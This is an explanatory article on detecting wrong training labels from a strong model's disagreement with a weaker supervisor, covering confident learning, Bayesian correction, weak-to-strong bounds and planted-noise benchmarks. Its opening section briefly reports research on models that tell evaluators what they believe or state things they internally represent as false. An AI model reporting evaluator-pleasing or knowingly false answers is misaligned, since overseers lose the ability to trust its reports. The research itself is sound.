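# Using a strong model's disagreement with its labels to find supervisor errors

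## What a disagreement between a model and a label can mean

Developers train many machine-learning models on labels, which are answers attached to the training examples, such as "true" or "false" for a statement or a mark for the better of two replies. The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels. When the supervisor is less capable at the task than the model being trained, the supervisor is called weak and the model strong. Some of a weak supervisor's labels will be wrong, and a strong model will sometimes confidently contradict a label. Several methods treat such a contradiction as a sign that the supervisor made an error. The usefulness of these methods depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees, and on what happens when it is mistaken or has a reason to mislead.

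Antibiotics kill bacteria but don't work against influenza, which is a virus, and many people believe they do. Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, reported that two in five adults in a 2024 French survey did not know that antibiotics are ineffective against flu. In *Public perception of the risks associated with antimicrobial resistance (AMR)*, a European Food Safety Authority survey in 12 countries, 47% of respondents knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses and 44% did not. Suppose a supervisor with this misconception labels the statement "Antibiotics cure the flu" as true, and a strong model gives it a 3% probability of being true.

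Training on that label pushes the 3% upward. It penalizes the answer that the model's own knowledge supports and rewards the supervisor's answer, so over many such labels the model can learn to answer as the supervisor would. Label errors can therefore affect a model's honesty as well as its accuracy. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own picture of the world. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent (one whose answers are optimal for the training objective under any change of circumstances) ends up giving the answer the evaluator believes. If the feedback has no errors, this outcome is still possible but no longer certain, because an agent that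 reports the truth and an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict score equally well in training. The two agents differ only on later questions that the evaluator would get wrong.

The theorem concerns ideal agents, and real models imitate less completely. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models of the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models were nearly always more accurate than their supervisors. They measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the strong model's gain over the weak supervisor's accuracy divided by the gain that correct labels would have brought. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the supervisor, and 1 means the strong model did as well as it would have with correct labels. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard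 language tasks. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually recovered about a tenth. Correcting the labels could add at most the unrecovered part of the gap.

### Four explanations

In the antibiotics case the label is plainly wrong, but a developer who sees only the disagreement does not know that. *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of models on bioengineering questions, lists what it can mean when almost every model contradicts an answer key: a hard question, ambiguous wording, a second defensible answer or an error in the key. These reduce to three explanations: the model is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the label is wrong. A fourth is that the model's output does not report what the model internally represents.

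Wrong labels occur even in simple and widely used datasets. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cite a school arithmetic problem that mentions 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key has 2. For harder problems, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists sort 308 apparent model errors by cause. The fault lay with the question or its reference answer in 194 cases, with the grader in 95 and with the model in 19. A grader's error involves no real disagreement between the model and the label. In one case the model gave P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18, which are equal. Current models solve most of these problems once experts have repaired the materials, so the 19 cases should not be used to estimate how often models err in general.

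Models learn from text that people wrote, including their misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested the models of the time on 817 questions chosen because some people answer them falsely. GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models have since reversed that trend, so a popular misconception now probably comes from the supervisor more often than from the model. Models still make confident errors on difficult questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. If the published answer keys are correct, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on the hardest one.

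Sometimes neither the model nor the label is clearly wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found a problem in which the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, observe that "mislabelled" has no clear meaning when the information in an example fits one class 99% of the time and another class 1% of the time, since a label from the rarer class may be accurate.

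The pattern of answers across several models gives a clue to why they disagree with a label. Vendrow and colleagues expected models to contradict a wrong answer key and to disagree with one another on a badly written question. An audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) partly supports this. Of 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed, 18 had a wrong key, 1 had an outdated key, 22 had an equally defensible alternative and 24 were ambiguous or flawed. The audit upheld the key on the other 42, where the models were presumably wrong. Of 445 questions that divided the four leading models, only 4 had a wrong key, while 39 were ambiguous or flawed. The auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5, and any error it shares with the twelve would inflate the count of wrong keys, although a second reviewer had instructions to defend each key.

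The remaining explanation is that a model's output may not match what it represents. Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's statement from the truth and from the model's belief, which they take to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They call a model inaccurate if its belief is false and dishonest if its statement departs from its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute while honesty under pressure fell, so more capable models won't necessarily report their beliefs more faithfully. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that released Qwen3 models make false statements about politically censored topics, even though the same models can classify those statements as false.

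A model's output can also differ from what its activations represent without any pressure or censorship. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and a truth probe is a simple classifier that uses them to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained this kind of classifier on three open-weight models. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the models' own output probabilities did, by an average relative margin of 40%. A model may therefore contradict a correct label that its activations support, or repeat a wrong label that its activations contradict. It might also misreport deliberately.

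### Three responses

A flag marks an example whose label may be wrong. The developer can then relabel the example with the model's answer, reduce its weight in training (possibly to zero), or have an expert adjudicate by deciding whether the label, the model or neither is right.

Relabelling fixes the example if the label is wrong. If the model is wrong, relabelling replaces a correct label with an error and trains the model on its own mistake. Down-weighting does less harm when a flag is mistaken, because it loses only some of the information in a good example, but the loss is uneven across examples. George and colleagues warn that rare, correctly labelled examples are hard to tell from mislabelled ones, so dropping suspicious examples can degrade the model on under-represented cases. An expert can also recognise an ambiguous question, which no new label will fix, and rewrite or remove it,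 but this requires expert time for every flag.

The choice of response depends on the precision of the flags, which is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and their recall, which is the share of wrong labels that get flagged. When precision is low, relabelling does harm by replacing correct labels with wrong ones, and reviewers spend much of their time checking labels that were correct. Low recall leaves errors in the data whichever response the developer picks.

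### Random errors, systematic errors and held-out predictions

A random error, such as a slip of the hand, follows no pattern that a model could learn. A systematic error follows a rule. For example, a supervisor who thinks that antibiotics cure the flu will probably also say that they cure colds. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that human labelling errors are structured, varying by document and by labeller, and that ambiguous items were about nine times more likely to be mislabelled. Its measure of ambiguity came from the labelling patterns themselves, so the figure may be exaggerated.

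A model that trains for long enough on a wrong label can memorise it. Its prediction then agrees with the label, so the error isn't flagged. Developers therefore rely on held-out predictions, which are made on examples whose labels the model did not train on. A common way to get them is cross-validation, which involves dividing the data into, say, five parts, training on four, predicting the fifth, and rotating until every example has a held-out prediction. Confident learning, a family of methods for estimating which labels are wrong, starts from such predictions. George and colleagues describe an alternative that follows each example during training, because models tend to fit regular examples early and mislabelled ones late.

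Holding out an example works against random errors but much less well against systematic ones, because the model learns the same misconception from the rest of the data. In experiments by Burns and colleagues on reply preferences, when the supervisor was far weaker than the strong model, the strong model's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had gone through the data once. It was learning the supervisor's errors as though they were part of the task, and not memorising repeated examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice. Larger models agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did.

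### A worked example

Suppose 500 of 10,000 true-or-false labels (5%) are wrong, and a developer flags every label the model disagrees with. The model's held-out answers are 95% accurate, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. It will then dispute 95% of the 500 wrong labels, which is 475, and 5% of the 9,500 right labels, which is also 475. The flags catch 475 of the 500 wrong labels (95% recall), but only half of the 950 flagged labels are wrong (50% precision). Precision is much lower than the model's accuracy because right labels outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

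In general, if *w* is the share of wrong labels, *a* the model's accuracy on the wrongly labelled statements and *e* its error rate on the correctly labelled ones, then

precision = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*e*), and recall = *a*.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the same model disagrees with 1,900 wrong labels and 400 right ones, and precision rises to about 83%. If 5% are wrong and the model shares half of the supervisor's errors, it still disagrees with 475 right labels but with only 250 wrong ones, so recall falls to 50% and precision to about 34%.

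| Case | Wrong labels at the start | Disputes over wrong labels | Disputes over right labels | Precision | Recall | Wrong labels after relabelling every dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, independent errors | 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% | 95% | 500 |
| 20% wrong, independent errors | 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 95% | 500 |
| 5% wrong, half of them shared | 500 | 250 | 475 | 34% | 50% | 725 |

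Relabelling every dispute replaces the supervisor's answers with the model's. This leaves the number of errors unchanged in the first case, removes three quarters of them in the second and adds 225 in the third. On a true-or-false question with a definite answer, a dispute means that exactly one side is wrong, so precision exceeds 50% only if the model makes fewer errors overall than the supervisor. Expert review can help even when the model makes as many errors as the supervisor. An expert who reads the 950 flags in the first case finds 475 wrong labels, whereas 950 labels picked at random would contain about 48. Dropping the 950 would leave 25 wrong labels among 9,050, but it would also discard 475 correct ones.

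Selecting disagreements where the model is confident can raise precision if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If a calibrated model is 99% sure of its answers on 10,000 statements, again with 5% of labels wrong and independent errors, it disagrees with 495 wrong labels and 95 right ones, a precision of 84%. This is well below 99% because calibration over all answers does not guarantee calibration on the disputed ones, where the label is evidence against the model.

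When models and human labels disagree, each can be right about half the time. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model re-graded 40 proofs on which model judges and human graders had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the judges on 18 and with the humans on 22, though it may share blind spots with the judges.

The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent. Models can share errors with each other. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), for example, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. A strong model can also learn its supervisor's errors from the labels or from the human text that misled the supervisor. A model and a label that share an error don't disagree. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions on which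 at least one model disagreed with the answer key, so they treat their count of faulty questions as a lower bound.

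## How statistical methods infer which labels are wrong

In the worked example, the share of wrong labels and the model's error rates were known. In practice, a developer has only the labels and the model's predictions, and must infer from them how many labels are wrong and which ones.

### Confident learning

Confident learning counts the examples with one label that the model confidently places in another class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts from held-out predictions, which give every example a probability for each class.

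The developer then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class on the examples labelled with it. Suppose a dataset has 6,000 statements labelled true and 4,000 labelled false. If the model gives "true" an average probability of 0.8 on the 6,000 and "false" an average probability of 0.7 on the 4,000, those averages are the two thresholds.

A statement looks false if the model gives "false" a probability of at least 70%, and looks true if it gives "true" at least 80%. "Antibiotics cure the flu", labelled true but given a 97% probability of being false, counts as a statement labelled true that looks false. If the model gave it only a 60% probability of being false, the model would still disagree with the label, but the statement wouldn't count as looking either true or false. With more than two classes, an example can reach several thresholds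 at once, and it then goes to the class with the highest probability.

The counts might come out as follows.

| | Looks true | Looks false | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled true | 4,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Labelled false | 200 | 3,000 | 800 | 4,000 |

To estimate how many labels are wrong, the developer sets aside the "neither" column and scales each row up to its full total. Of the 5,000 confident cases labelled true, 500 (10%) look false, which scales to 600 of all 6,000 cases labelled true. Of the 3,200 confident cases labelled false, 200 look true, which scales to 250 of all 4,000 cases labelled false. The estimated total is 850 wrong labels, or 8.5% of the data. By these estimates, the supervisor labelled about 14% of the false statements true (600 of 4,350) and about 4% of the true statements false (250 of 5,650).

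The simplest way to clean the data is to remove the 700 statements whose label and appearance conflict, which Northcutt and colleagues do by default. The developer can instead remove all 850 by ranking, taking out the 600 statements labelled true with the lowest probability of being true and the 250 labelled false with the lowest probability of being false. Another ranking uses the margin, the gap between the probability of the suspected class and that of the given label. With only two classes, both rankings give the same order because the two probabilities sum to one. When training on the remaining statements, the developer gives extra weight to classes that lost many examples, here about 1.16 for false statements and 1.05 for true ones.

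The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If the model generally gives "true" high probabilities, the threshold for "true" rises too. Taking the model's most probable answer instead would make too many statements look true. In tests on a set of small photographs with planted label errors, confident learning did better than seven other methods.

### The conditions for finding every error

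Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones. The main condition is that the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In their example, someone labelling photographs is more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub, but the chance of each mistake is the same for every leopard. For the statements above, this assumes that every false statement has the same 14% chance of being labelled true, whether it concerns antibiotics or the capital of France.

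The theorem has three further conditions. Each label must be more likely for its own class than for any other, so a true statement must be more likely than a false one to be labeled "true". No example may reach two thresholds. Errors in the model's probabilities must not move an example across a threshold. If the supervisor labels 86% of false statements correctly, an ideal predictor of labels gives each false statement an 86% probability of the label "false". With a threshold of 70%, the model's estimate for one of these statements can be up to 16 percentage points too low without changing the result.

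This last condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires the model to put every example on the correct side of its threshold. It is plausible if errors are random within a class. It fails when the supervisor has a misconception, because the model learns it from the other labels even when an example is held out, and confident learning then counts the wrong label as correct. A strong model that answers from its earlier training instead of learning from these labels avoids this problem but makes its own mistakes.

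Real label noise is rarely class-conditional. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that hard, ambiguous or degraded examples are more likely to be mislabeled than easy ones of the same class. The class-conditional assumption fails completely when the supervisor is itself a model. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that such a supervisor gives a fixed answer to each input, so its error rate on any one example is either 0 or 1.

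### Signals from training

Other methods score each label by how the model responds to it during training. The most common score is the loss, which for classification is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label. A label with a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 3% has a loss of about 3.5. Because models tend to fit regular examples before mislabelled ones, a developer can treat labels with a low loss early in training as clean and flag the rest. Developers can also track the margin over training for the same purpose.

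Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) warn in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that selecting examples with small losses can leave out hard examples near the boundary between classes, which are informative for training. The method can also miss systematic errors, because a model may learn a recurring misconception as early as a correct rule, and the wrong labels will then have low losses too.

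### A Bayesian version

A more flexible method lets the supervisor's error rate vary from one example to the next. For an example *x*, Bayes' rule gives

P(truth | label, *x*) ∝ P(label | truth, *x*) × P(truth | *x*).

P(truth | *x*) is the model's probability for each possible answer before it takes the label into account. P(label | truth, *x*) is the chance that the supervisor would give this label if that answer were correct. The developer multiplies the two for each answer, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

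Suppose the model is 90% sure that a statement is false and the supervisor labelled it true. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, "false" scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "true" scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability that the statement is false is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If the supervisor is 95% accurate, the scores are 0.045 and 0.095 and the probability falls to 32%. When a supervisor is equally accurate on true and false statements, the model's answer is more probable than the label only if the model's confidence exceeds the supervisor's accuracy.

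The supervisor's accuracy on the particular example can matter more than overall accuracy. In the antibiotics case, the model was 97% sure that the statement was false. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time on every kind of statement, the label has a 63% probability of being wrong. If the supervisor is right only 40% of the time about popular medical myths, that probability rises to 98%.

These error rates are hard to estimate because the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Relabeler for estimating them. Relabeler first accepts a label as clean if it matches the majority label among similar examples, and treats the rest as suspicious. It trains a classifier on the clean set, moves suspicious examples into that set if the classifier predicts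 their labels, and repeats until no more examples move. The classifier then supplies P(truth | *x*). To estimate the error rates, Relabeler trains a second network on the pattern of labels among the suspicious examples and uses it to produce artificial labels for the clean ones. A third network learns how a correct label turns into a wrong one from the pairs of clean and artificial labels.

Relabeler's results varied widely across tests where researchers planted errors that depended on the example. On a set of news articles with 40% of the labels wrong, 89% of its changes were correct, and the share of wrong labels fell to 14%. On a set of photographs in 100 classes with 20% of the labels wrong, only 38% of its changes were correct, and about 20% of the labels were still wrong. The method can also fail at its first stage, where an error shared by similar examples enters the clean set and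 the classifier then learns it as correct.

### Where independence and calibration enter

The examples above assumed that the supervisor was 80% or 95% accurate regardless of the model's answer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. An exact calculation requires the probability that the supervisor gives a particular label, given both the true label and the model's answer. Using the supervisor's general error rate instead assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, the model's answer provides no further information about the supervisor's label.

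Shared errors shift the odds in a dispute towards whichever side is more accurate overall. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% sure that each statement in a large group is false, and the supervisor is 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of the statements, the supervisor alone on 18% and the model alone on 8%, so the model is right in 69% of disputes, as above. If both are wrong on 5%, the supervisor alone is wrong on 15% and the model alone on 5%, so the model is right in 75% of disputes. With the 95% accurate supervisor, raising the share of statements both get wrong from 0.5% to 3% lowers the share of disputes in which the model is right from 32% to 22%.

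Kerrigan and colleagues tested the formula on photographs. In one case, a person labelled a bear as a dog, the calibrated model gave "bear" a probability of 78%, and combining the two gave it 74%. On a set of distorted photographs, people were wrong about 10% of the time, the model 11%, and the combination under 7%. On these images, the dependence between human and model errors appeared fairly weak. There is less reason to expect this on questions of fact, where a person and a language model may have learned the same mistake from the same texts.

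The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, and a developer who checks calibration against the weak labels will get the wrong answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure that each statement in a set is true. A supervisor with 80% accuracy will label 74% of them true (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the model will look overconfident by 16 points. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that collecting more labels from the same supervisors does not in general remove this bias, and that recalibrating a model to match such labels can make it worse calibrated to the truth. If the supervisor's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. In this example, the developer subtracts 20%, the rate at which false statements are labeled true, from 74% and divides the result by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, to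 recover 90%.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

The methods so far concern individual labels. Disagreement can also indicate how far a strong model, trained on weak labels, has improved on its supervisor overall. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained model's outputs and the weak labels. Their theorem is

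strong model's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. The strong model's gain is then at least as large as its disagreement with the labels it trained on.

The theorem assumes that the task is to predict a number under squared loss. The functions available to the strong model must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. This holds when developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed model, but not in general when they train the whole network. Training must find the available function closest to the weak labels, and the true function must be among those available. The weak labels can be wrong in any way.

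The proof treats the truth as a point inside the convex set and the weak labels as a point that may lie outside it. Training finds the point in the set nearest to the weak labels. From there, the directions to the truth and to the weak labels must be at least 90 degrees apart, since otherwise a small step towards the truth would reach a point in the set closer to the weak labels. In the triangle formed by the three points, the squared distance between the weak labels and the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Rearranging this inequality gives the theorem.

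Suppose the strong model represents four paraphrases of "Antibiotics cure the flu" identically, so it must give all four the same score, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The correct score is 0, but the score that best fits the labels is their average.

| Weak labels | Strong model's answer | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Strong model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
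| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the supervisor mislabels one of the four paraphrases, the strong model averages out the mistake, and its answer rounds to 0, which is correct for all four. If the supervisor mislabels three, the model's squared error is still lower than the supervisor's by the amount of the misfit, but its rounded answer is wrong for all four, including the one the supervisor got right. Lower squared error therefore does not always mean higher accuracy. If the supervisor mislabels all four, the model reproduces the mistake exactly, so the misfit is zero and the model's error equals the supervisor's.

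If the strong model can only approximate the truth, or is trained on a limited number of examples, Charikar and colleagues' bound has extra error terms that can outweigh a small misfit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive the exact gain over the supervisor for a model that fits a linear function to fixed features. The gain equals the part of the supervisor's error that the model cannot represent, minus the error the model would have made even with correct labels. The model inherits in full any error that it can represent. In two cases they construct, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the model's error is 3 when it cannot represent the supervisor's largest error and 6 when it can.

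### Pseudolabel correction

Lang and colleagues explain why a classifier might be unable to copy its supervisor's errors. They call it pseudolabel correction when a model trained on a weaker model's labels makes fewer errors than those labels contain. Their argument relies on neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of the same text. If most wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, and the model usually gives neighbours the same answer, then it can't reproduce the wrong labels without also contradicting many correct ones.

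They measure this with an expansion number *c*. Roughly, any large enough group of correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and the share of wrongly labelled examples that it reaches must be more than *c* times the group's own share of the correctly labelled ones. If the supervisor's error rate within a class is α, below one half, then under further technical conditions

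strong model's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + a penalty for inconsistent answers to neighbours.

Without expansion, *c* is 0 and the bound is no better than the sum of the disagreement and the supervisor's error rate. When *c* exceeds two thirds, the middle term becomes negative, and the bound can fall below α.

Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews labelled by a crude rule, which marked a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the measured expansion was 0.85. A simple classifier using a pretrained language model's features was wrong on at most 4% of them across five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, expansion was only 0.50, and the classifier's error reached 35%, so there was no correction. Correction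 also depends on the features, because a classifier that sees only which words occur could learn the rule itself and copy every error.

A strong model can correct a supervisor's scattered slips but repeat its misconceptions. If the supervisor mislabels one statement about antibiotics but labels its paraphrases correctly, the correct labels give the model evidence against the error. If the supervisor mislabels the paraphrases too, their labels support the wrong answer.

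### The limits of refinement

Label refinement tries to improve on weak labels by giving them to the strong model as evidence and asking it to write new ones. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that both refinement and ordinary training on weak labels can fail to converge on the truth, even with unlimited data.

A strong model's output can be modeled as a mixture of hidden ways of answering, such as different personas. The desired model uses the same ways of answering in different proportions. The weak labels contain information about those proportions but are biased, and training on them builds the bias into the strong model. In refinement, the strong model corrects the labels, so it has to infer from them which way of answering is wanted. Any alternative that could also have produced those labels keeps some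 weight. When the model corrects one label at a time, the weight on a wrong alternative shrinks exponentially as the weak labels it would produce move further from those of the right one, so the remaining error can be small. The error can be large if the strong model misjudges how the weak labels are biased.

A different procedure does converge under Somerstep and colleagues' assumptions. It estimates the proportions from the weak labels, takes the answers from the strong model, and combines the two. They regard it as too idealised for practical tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a toy test, a version of it taught GPT-4o-mini a persona without lowering accuracy. Training directly on the weak labels lowered accuracy, and refinement taught the persona only partly.

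### Why labels alone cannot reveal a consistent error

Suppose a supervisor labels as true every statement that antibiotics cure a viral illness. The labels would be the same in a world where antibiotics did cure viral illnesses and the supervisor was right, however many the developer collected. An algorithm that uses only the statements and their labels must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

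*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes this kind of proof, in which the learner cannot tell which of two accounts of the truth is correct. A classic result covers malicious noise, where an adversary chooses how to corrupt some of the examples. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if the share of corrupted examples is at least ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% for a target of 5%. Algorithms can tolerate some other kinds of label noise at rates close to 50%. Errors from a supervisor's misconception cluster on one subject instead of scattering, even though the supervisor isn't an adversary.

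Random errors create a milder form of the problem. If a supervisor labels 74% of a group of similar statements true, the supervisor could always be right, or 90% of the statements could be true and the supervisor 80% accurate. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), knowing the supervisor's error rates is enough to recover the true proportions, but the labels cannot determine both without further assumptions.

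Collecting more labels for the same example can help identify which are wrong. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro prove that with *C* classes the developer needs at least 2*C* − 1 noisy labels per example, which is three for true-or-false questions. Their proof assumes the labels are drawn independently, so three labels from people who all believe the same myth do not meet the requirement. Hanada and Futami add that the observed labels would look the same if every correct answer were reversed and the supervisors' error rates were swapped to match. The developer therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that a particular supervisor labels true statements "true" more often than false ones.

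Such assumptions are more necessary when error rates can vary by example. *MIND* (2026) assumes that a few recurring error patterns generate all the rates, which makes the rates recoverable. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, on every example, the chance of mislabelling a true answer and the chance of mislabelling a false one add up to less than 1. The supervisor in the antibiotics case violates this condition because the label is "true" whatever the facts. The two chances are therefore 0 and 1, which add up to exactly 1, and the label carries no information about the truth.

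A strong model can expose such an error only if it has relevant knowledge from another source, usually pretraining. In the Bayesian formula, this knowledge enters through P(truth | *x*).

Comparing several supervisors doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two supervisors give identical answers but the truth differs. A student trained on one supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other. Without verified labels, any procedure for determining whether the student is more accurate will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not which errors they share. A limited number of verified labels can settle which supervisors to rely on. The number needed depends on how much the supervisors'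 answers leave unresolved, not on the size of the student model's representation.

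## Tests in which the wrong labels are known in advance

A researcher can test a detection method by taking a dataset with trusted labels, changing some of them, and comparing the method's flags with a record of the changes. This gives both precision and recall. With natural errors, checking the flagged labels is enough to measure precision, but measuring recall requires checking the unflagged labels too.

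### Flipped labels on photographs

Many of these tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% or 40% of its training labels at random, making some confusions between classes more likely than others, and then applied confident learning to find them. With 20% of the labels wrong, the standard version had a recall of 86–88% and a precision of 67–70%. With 40% wrong, recall was 84–91% and precision 77–78%.

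The training set has 50,000 photographs. With 20% of them mislabeled, the method found about 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels and also flagged about 4,200 correct ones, or 11% of the correct labels. If only 5% of the labels were wrong and the method flagged the same shares of wrong and correct labels, its precision would be about 30%. A model trained on cleaner labels would probably raise fewer false flags, but a test with many planted errors can still overstate the method's precision on a cleaner dataset.

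Removing the flagged photographs improved accuracy despite the false flags. With 20% of the labels wrong, a network trained on the remaining photographs classified 91% of test photographs correctly, compared with 78% for one trained on the full set. With 40% wrong, the figures were 87% and 60%. With 70% wrong, removal raised accuracy only from 27% to 32%.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests confident learning with a newer network already trained on a much larger collection of photographs. It compares labels flipped at random with labels flipped to a similar class, such as truck to automobile or deer to horse. It also uses sets of labels that people gave to the same photographs. The recall figures below are calculated from the precision and the share of labels flagged.

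| Source of the wrong CIFAR-10 labels | Share wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 96% | 97% |
| Flips to a similar class | 20% | 77% | 67% |
| One person's label for each photograph | 17% | 94% | 82% |
| Several people's labels combined | 8% | 92% | 64% |

Both kinds of flip made a fifth of the labels wrong, but flips to a similar class were much harder to find. If 40% of trucks are labeled "automobile", a model trained on them will give a held-out truck about a 40% probability of being an automobile, so the wrong label will not look very suspicious. When 20% of labels are random errors, each of the nine wrong classes gets a probability of only about 2%. On CIFAR-100, flips to a similar class made 40% of the labels wrong, and precision was 56%, not far above the 40% expected from picking labels at random.

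Combining several people's labels halved the number of errors but made the remaining ones harder to find, probably because combining removes mistakes that only one person made and leaves mistakes on photographs that misled several people.

Li and colleagues also show that checking labels works much better before the model memorises them. In the noisiest set of human labels, 39.4% were wrong. The network disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after forty passes. Those later disagreements included only about 1% of the wrong labels.

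One proposed method finds wrong labels after a network has memorised them. A gradient lists how each of the network's weights would have to change to fit a label better. Memorising a label shrinks its gradient, but the pattern across the weights still depends on both the photograph and the label. The method compares this pattern with the average for each class, tries the closest other class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better. It found 72% of the wrong human labels in the same set, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It was much less effective on text, where its average score for separating wrong labels from right ones was 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

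### Errors that people made

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, built their tests from real human mistakes. They took datasets with two sets of labels, one more reliable than the other, and treated the more reliable set as the truth. They then put human errors back in three ways:

- They replaced some correct labels with the dissenting labels of individual annotators, as if quality control had missed them.
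- They picked an annotator and used all of that person's wrong labels, which imitates a gap in training.
- They used the annotators' majority vote wherever it was wrong.

The majority errors are the closest of the three to a shared misconception.

One dataset contains 1,827 tweets with each word labeled by part of speech. Another contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A third contains 1,279 legal documents labeled by both experts and non-experts. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on the noisy labels and ranked held-out examples by their loss. Their best version averaged the probabilities of three of these models.

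They first checked as many of the top-ranked labels as there were errors in the data. Precision and recall are then equal. If 100 labels are wrong and checking the top 100 finds 66 of them, both are 66%. The last column of the table gives the recall from checking twice as many labels.

| Dataset | Confident learning with a simpler model | Loss of three language models | The same three with confident learning | Recall of the loss ranking, twice as many checked |
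|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in tweets, 5% wrong | 36% | 66% | 69% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs, 5% wrong | 18% | 46% | 47% | 68% |
| Words in tweets, majority errors, 20% wrong | 44% | 48% | 48% | 65% |
| Legal documents, non-expert labels | 31% | 38% | 38% | 69% |

Confident learning added at most three percentage points when it used the same language models. Most of the improvement over the older results therefore came from a better model. Across 13 language models, those with a lower loss on the task also found errors more precisely, which suggests that error detection improves as models improve.

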